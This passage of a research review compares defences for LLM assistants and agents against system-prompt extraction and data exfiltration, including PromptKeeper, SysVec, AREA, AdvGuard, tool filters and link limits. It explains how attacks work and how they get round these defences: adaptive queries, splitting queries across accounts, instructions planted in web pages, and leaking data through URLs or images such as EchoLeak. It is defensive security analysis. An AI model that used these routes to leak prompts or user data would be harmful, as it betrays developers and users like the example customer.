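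If a reply fails, PromptKeeper discards it and runs the model again with a dummy prompt, which has the same length and language as the real one but contains only general instructions. Jiang and colleagues chose this over a refusal because a refusal can confirm a guess. For example, the competitor could write out possible discount rules and ask the assistant to repeat each one. If the assistant repeated the wrong rules but refused to repeat the right one, he would know which rule was real. The second reply doesn't confirm the guess because it doesn't depend on the real prompt.

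The drawback of this test is false alarms. Harmless replies also depend on the system prompt, because they follow the developer's instructions. In the method as described, the first group consists of replies to realistic queries, so the test would reject about 95 per cent of replies to customers if their queries were similar. The real figure depends on which queries the provider uses for calibration. After a false alarm, the customer gets an answer from a general chatbot that doesn't have the company's rules.

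Yang and colleagues attribute PromptKeeper's low quality scores to false alarms. Its test works best when harmless replies have similar values of M, but these values vary widely for open-ended questions.

PromptKeeper did far better in Nayan and colleagues' adaptive tests, where at most 1 per cent of the extracted prompts were exact copies. Those tests measured only leakage, so a defence that replaced most replies with generic ones would have scored just as well. They also used different models and attacks. Together, the results suggest that PromptKeeper can prevent copying but may disrupt normal service, and that a provider should first measure how often it raises false alarms on real customers' questions.

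Many developers also can't use the test because it requires the probability of every token in the reply, and commercial APIs usually return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens. Jiang and colleagues could therefore evaluate it only on open models.

### Replacing the readable prompt

PromptObfuscation and SysVec remove the text that an attacker wants to copy. A model normally first converts each token of the system prompt into a list of numbers. PromptObfuscation replaces these with trained lists, called a soft prompt, that have a similar effect on the model's replies but do not correspond to readable words. SysVec instead adds learned vectors to the model's intermediate layers, so the instructions are not in the context window at all.

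The provider trains the vectors on example questions and replies until the model behaves much as it did with the written prompt. Any instruction the examples don't cover may be lost. If no example includes a customer who is about to book elsewhere, the travel assistant may never learn to offer its discount. A real system prompt can contain dozens of such conditions, and Yang and colleagues attribute the low quality scores to gaps in the examples.

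SysVec's low leakage scores may partly reflect instructions that no longer work, since an assistant that has lost its discount rule cannot reveal it. If the rule still works, an attacker can learn it by posing as a customer and watching when the assistant offers the discount.

PromptObfuscation and SysVec both require training for every new prompt. On an Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip, this took 31 to 39 minutes per prompt for PromptObfuscation and 12 to 30 for SysVec. The provider also needs access to the model's internals, so developers who use a closed model through an API can't use these defences.

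Some independent evidence supports moving protective instructions out of the text. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-3-27B repeated its system prompt at the start of a reply after the researchers placed the prompt behind 200 examples of an attack. The paper recommends changing the model's internal activations where such leaks matter, but it gives only one example and leaves further study to others.

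### AREA

AREA keeps the written system prompt and adds a soft prompt after the secrecy instruction. The model receives four parts in this order:

system prompt + secrecy instruction + soft prompt + user's message

Yang and colleagues designed it to counter attention drift, the shift of attention from the secrecy instruction to the attacker's query. The secrecy instruction includes a fixed sentence with which the model should refuse. Training changes only the soft prompt, which it adjusts to make this total as small as possible:

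Loss = λ_t L_t + λ_b L_b + λ_u L_u

L_t falls as the first output token gives more attention to the secrecy instruction and less to the user's message. L_b falls as the model becomes more likely to answer attacks with the fixed refusal. L_u penalises any change in normal behaviour. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's token probabilities with and without the defence, measured on ordinary questions. The provider chooses how much each aim matters by setting the three weights, λ.

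Training used 200 ordinary questions and 20 attack queries, and took about nine minutes per prompt. In LeakBench, AREA reduced leakage to between 1.40 and 2.06. Its quality scores were 0.4 to 0.8 points below those of a plain secrecy instruction, a much smaller loss than with SysVec.

Yang and colleagues rank AREA first, but SysVec had the lowest leakage score on all three models. Their ranking uses the harmonic mean of secrecy and usefulness, on which AREA scored 0.67 to 0.77 and SysVec 0.53 to 0.60. A company that cared far more about secrecy than about the quality of replies could reasonably choose SysVec.

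The researchers also attacked AREA with queries written by someone who knew how it worked. Its leakage scores stayed between 1.00 and 1.34, compared with 6.09 to 7.54 without a defence. In a stronger test, an LLM repeatedly rewrote its queries, and those whose replies were closest to the true prompt were kept. After 90 rounds, the semantic similarity between the replies and the prompt reached about 0.67.

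A real attacker could not choose queries that way without already having the prompt, so the test gives an upper limit. The replies contained mostly paraphrases, which the researchers treat as a moderate leak, but a paraphrase of the discount rule would be a complete success for the competitor. Changing the weight given to preserving normal behaviour restored some of the protection.

AREA may be easier to deploy than the other trained defences. Yang and colleagues tested it in three agents built with AgentScope, an open-source framework. AgentScope does not accept soft prompts, so they converted AREA's vectors into ordinary text. The converted defence still reduced leakage, and the agents worked about as well as before. PromptObfuscation, converted in the same way, damaged the performance of an agent with many rules and another that searched documents. These results are encouraging, but they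 all come from AREA's designers.

### AdvGuard

The defences described so far examine one query or reply at a time. AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues developed, also looks for series of related queries in a session. It reads only the user's messages, so a developer can put it in front of any model.

1. A small language model gives each message a risk score from 0 to 1, and AdvGuard can block a message that scores above 0.8.
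2. Software computes an embedding of every message that passes and links it to the most similar earlier message, if the two are similar enough. Related messages gradually form a group. The group's score is the sum of the similarities on its links, so it rises as the user asks more questions on the same subject.
3. When a group has at least 30 messages, a statistical test checks whether its score is unusually high. If it is, a neural network examines the pattern of links and decides whether the group is an attack. AdvGuard then blocks the rest of the session.

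The third step is necessary because honest users also return to one subject. Ana might send dozens of messages about a trip to Lisbon, and their total similarity could be as high as an attack's.

Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on a mix of ordinary questions and queries from four attack programs. It detected 91.14 to 100 per cent of the attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.40 per cent of the ordinary ones. On real multi-turn conversations, it detected every attack, with a false-positive rate of 1.34 to 3.42 per cent. Two existing filters, PromptGuard and LLM Guard, detected only about 35 and 72 per cent of LeakAgent's queries. Yang and colleagues similarly found that DataSentinel detected 38.3 per cent of the attacks in LeakBench. DataSentinel is designed to detect prompt injection, and a tool that recognises injected commands can easily miss a polite request for the system prompt.

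Some of AdvGuard's other figures do not fit the test described. The researchers say they used nine ordinary queries for each attack query. At the worst false-positive rate, 3.40 per cent, AdvGuard would flag about 31 ordinary queries for every 100 attacks, so 23 per cent of the alarms would be false. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, would be about 87 per cent, but the paper reports 98 per cent. The recall and false-positive rates may still be right, but either the mix of queries differed from the description or the F1 score is wrong.

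Attacks are also likely to be much rarer in real use. If one query in 1,000 were an attack and AdvGuard wrongly flagged 3.4 per cent of the rest, it would raise about 340 false alarms for every ten attacks. AdvGuard raised no false alarms on several sets of ordinary questions, so the rate would depend heavily on the application.

Because of the 30-message minimum, only AdvGuard's first step applies to shorter attacks. Zheng and colleagues needed an average of 4.8 turns to extract what they counted as a prompt from closed commercial models, and 11 turns for GPT-5.2-Codex. On its own, the first step detected 69 per cent of attack queries in the multi-turn tests, but its recall was 95 per cent or more on five other collections of attacks.

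When AdvGuard was placed between four open models and the attack programs PLeak and LeakAgent, the programs obtained exact copies of at most 1 per cent of the prompts. But LeakAgent's average ROUGE-L score on Qwen 2.5 was still 0.52, so it recovered a good deal of the wording. AdvGuard added an average of 33 milliseconds per query, which most users would not notice.

Nayan and colleagues exclude two important kinds of attack. One is collusion, in which an attacker divides questions among several accounts so that no session contains a suspicious series. The other is any attack that arrives through documents or tools, because AdvGuard checks only what the user types. It would therefore have missed EchoLeak, for example.

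### Keeping secrets and permissions outside the model

The travel assistant doesn't need its API key in its context window. The model can output a request for a hotel room, and the application's code can add the key when it contacts the booking service. If the key never enters the context window, no reply can depend on it, so the mutual information between the replies and the key is zero for every possible query. The developer only has to make sure that error messages and tool results don't bring the key into the context window.

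Jiang and colleagues make the same point about system prompts. Perfect privacy requires leaving the prompt out, but then the model cannot follow it. The developer can sometimes move a rule out of the prompt and into code. For example, the application could decide which customers qualify for a discount and show the model only the current customer's offer. A competitor could then learn his own offer but not the full rule. But the company could no longer rely on the model to judge from the conversation whether someone is about to book elsewhere.

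An attacker can still persuade the assistant to use a hidden key. The booking service should therefore check that the customer has authorised the payment, and the database should return only records that belong to the logged-in user. Ordinary software can enforce both rules, whatever text the model has read. These checks take engineering work and sometimes an extra confirmation from the user, but they do not make the model's replies worse.

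### Limiting tools, links and connections

Permissions like these do not protect Ana from an outsider who plants instructions in a web page, because the assistant is allowed to read her records. The developer has to limit what can leave the session.

One defence is to remove tools that a task does not need. In Alizadeh and colleagues' simulated bank, a tool filter stopped most attacks on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but it also reduced the completion rate on the original 16 tasks from 87.5 to 50.0 per cent. This is probably because the model has to choose its tools early and may exclude one it later needs.

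The bank was also a favourable case for a tool filter, because the attacker wanted the agent to send an email and few banking tasks require email. The travel assistant needs web search for almost every request, so a filter would leave that tool available to the attacker.

The developer can instead limit what each call may carry. If the hotel search accepts only one of 1,000 destinations and one of 365 arrival dates, a call can carry at most log₂ 1,000 + log₂ 365 ≈ 18.5 bits, while a free-text search could hold the whole insulin record. An attacker would need at least seven calls to get a 128-bit key through the restricted form, and the strange series of destinations might attract attention. But a single call could still reveal whether Ana has diabetes, because that takes only one bit. Narrow parameters therefore protect long secrets much better than short ones. They also prevent some useful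 searches, such as one for a hotel with a refrigerator in the room.

Links and images need similar limits. An application can refuse to load external images and let the agent contact only approved sites. EchoLeak got past this kind of restriction through an approved Microsoft service, so the developer has to check what each approved site can do. The application can also open only complete addresses that came from the user or a search result, which stops the model from adding private data to an address. Even then, an attacker who published 1,024 different addresses could learn up to 10 bits of private data by seeing which one the agent opened.

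Vendors have repaired many real products by closing these routes, which is good evidence that the measure stops known attacks but doesn't show how often it would stop new ones. Alizadeh and colleagues summarise earlier tests of TaskShield and RTBAS, which enforce security rules while an agent is running. Both reportedly cut the success rate of indirect attacks to single-digit percentages with little effect on the agent's work. But in 2025 they noted that nobody had systematically tested design-based defences such as CaMeL against attacks like theirs, which steal data the agent reads during a task.

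### Removing private data before it is sent

The developer can also remove private details before the text reaches the model. This protects those details from every later attack and from the model's provider. Langiu (2026), in *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling*, tested a small, locally run model that shortens and cleans each prompt before sending it to a cloud service.

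Langiu planted 3,250 invented secrets in 1,000 prompts and used a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters to remove them. The model missed 420, or 12.9 per cent. It removed every personal secret, such as medical data and national insurance numbers. The secrets it missed were all company secrets, such as keys and network addresses, in long, disorderly server logs, where it missed about a third.

A larger model did not always help. On the hardest prompts, a 30-billion-parameter coding model missed 54.4 per cent of 215 secrets, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model missed 3 of 250, or 1.2 per cent. The Llama model needs roughly ten times as much memory as the small model. Langiu recommends running a conventional scanner for keys and other fixed patterns before the language model, but the paper only projects how that combination would perform.

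Cleaning the prompts shortened them by 45 per cent on average, which made cloud use cheaper. An LLM judge also preferred the answers to the shortened prompts in 34 of 40 comparisons. Langiu argues from these results that saving tokens and protecting privacy are the same operation. But the long prompts shrank the most and contained all the missed secrets, which is evidence against that claim.

The data were synthetic and the results were unstable. In an earlier run with 40 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model let through at least one secret in every prompt, including those with personal data. A company would need to test such a filter on its own documents before relying on it.

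Removing private data can also remove information the task needs. Ana's hotel needs to know that she wants a refrigerator, but not that it is for insulin. A good filter would keep the request and remove the reason, which is harder than finding a number in a known format.

### The defences compared

| Defence | Attacks it addresses | Main cost | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy instruction | Simple requests for the system prompt | Almost none, but forceful wording can increase statistical leakage | Conflicting: strong against fixed queries on some models, weak against adaptive ones and in real applications |
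| Output filter | Exact or close copies in replies | Little, but it misses paraphrases and encoded text | Fair: two studies agree that it cuts exact copying |
| PromptKeeper | Copies and some paraphrases of the system prompt | Generic replies after false alarms, and access to token probabilities | Conflicting: strong in one comparison, uneven in LeakBench |
| PromptObfuscation and SysVec | Extraction of the written system prompt | Much worse replies, 12 to 39 minutes of training per prompt, and access to the model | Fair for small open models, untested on closed ones |
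| AREA | Extraction of the system prompt by fixed or adaptive queries | Slightly worse replies, nine minutes of training per prompt, and access to the model | Promising, but only from its designers |
| AdvGuard | Obvious requests, and long series of related queries in one session | 33 milliseconds per query, and up to 3.4 per cent of ordinary queries flagged | Promising, but only from its designers, with inconsistent F1 scores |
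| Credentials outside the context window | Theft of keys through replies or tool calls | Engineering work | Strong: follows from the design if the key never enters |
| Permissions outside the model | Access to other users' data, and unauthorised actions | Engineering work and some extra confirmations | Strong in principle, but depends on correct code |
| Tool filter | Planted instructions that need a tool unrelated to the task | Some tasks fail | Limited: one simulated bank and a 2024 model |
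| Narrow tool parameters | Large transfers of data through tool calls | Less flexible tools | A calculable limit on bits, but no measured success rate |
| Limits on links and connections | Exfiltration through web addresses and images | Some legitimate sites and images stop working | Good for known routes, thin for new ones |
| Removal of data before sending | Any later theft of the removed details | An extra model or scanner, and sometimes lost information | Limited: one author, invented data and unstable results |
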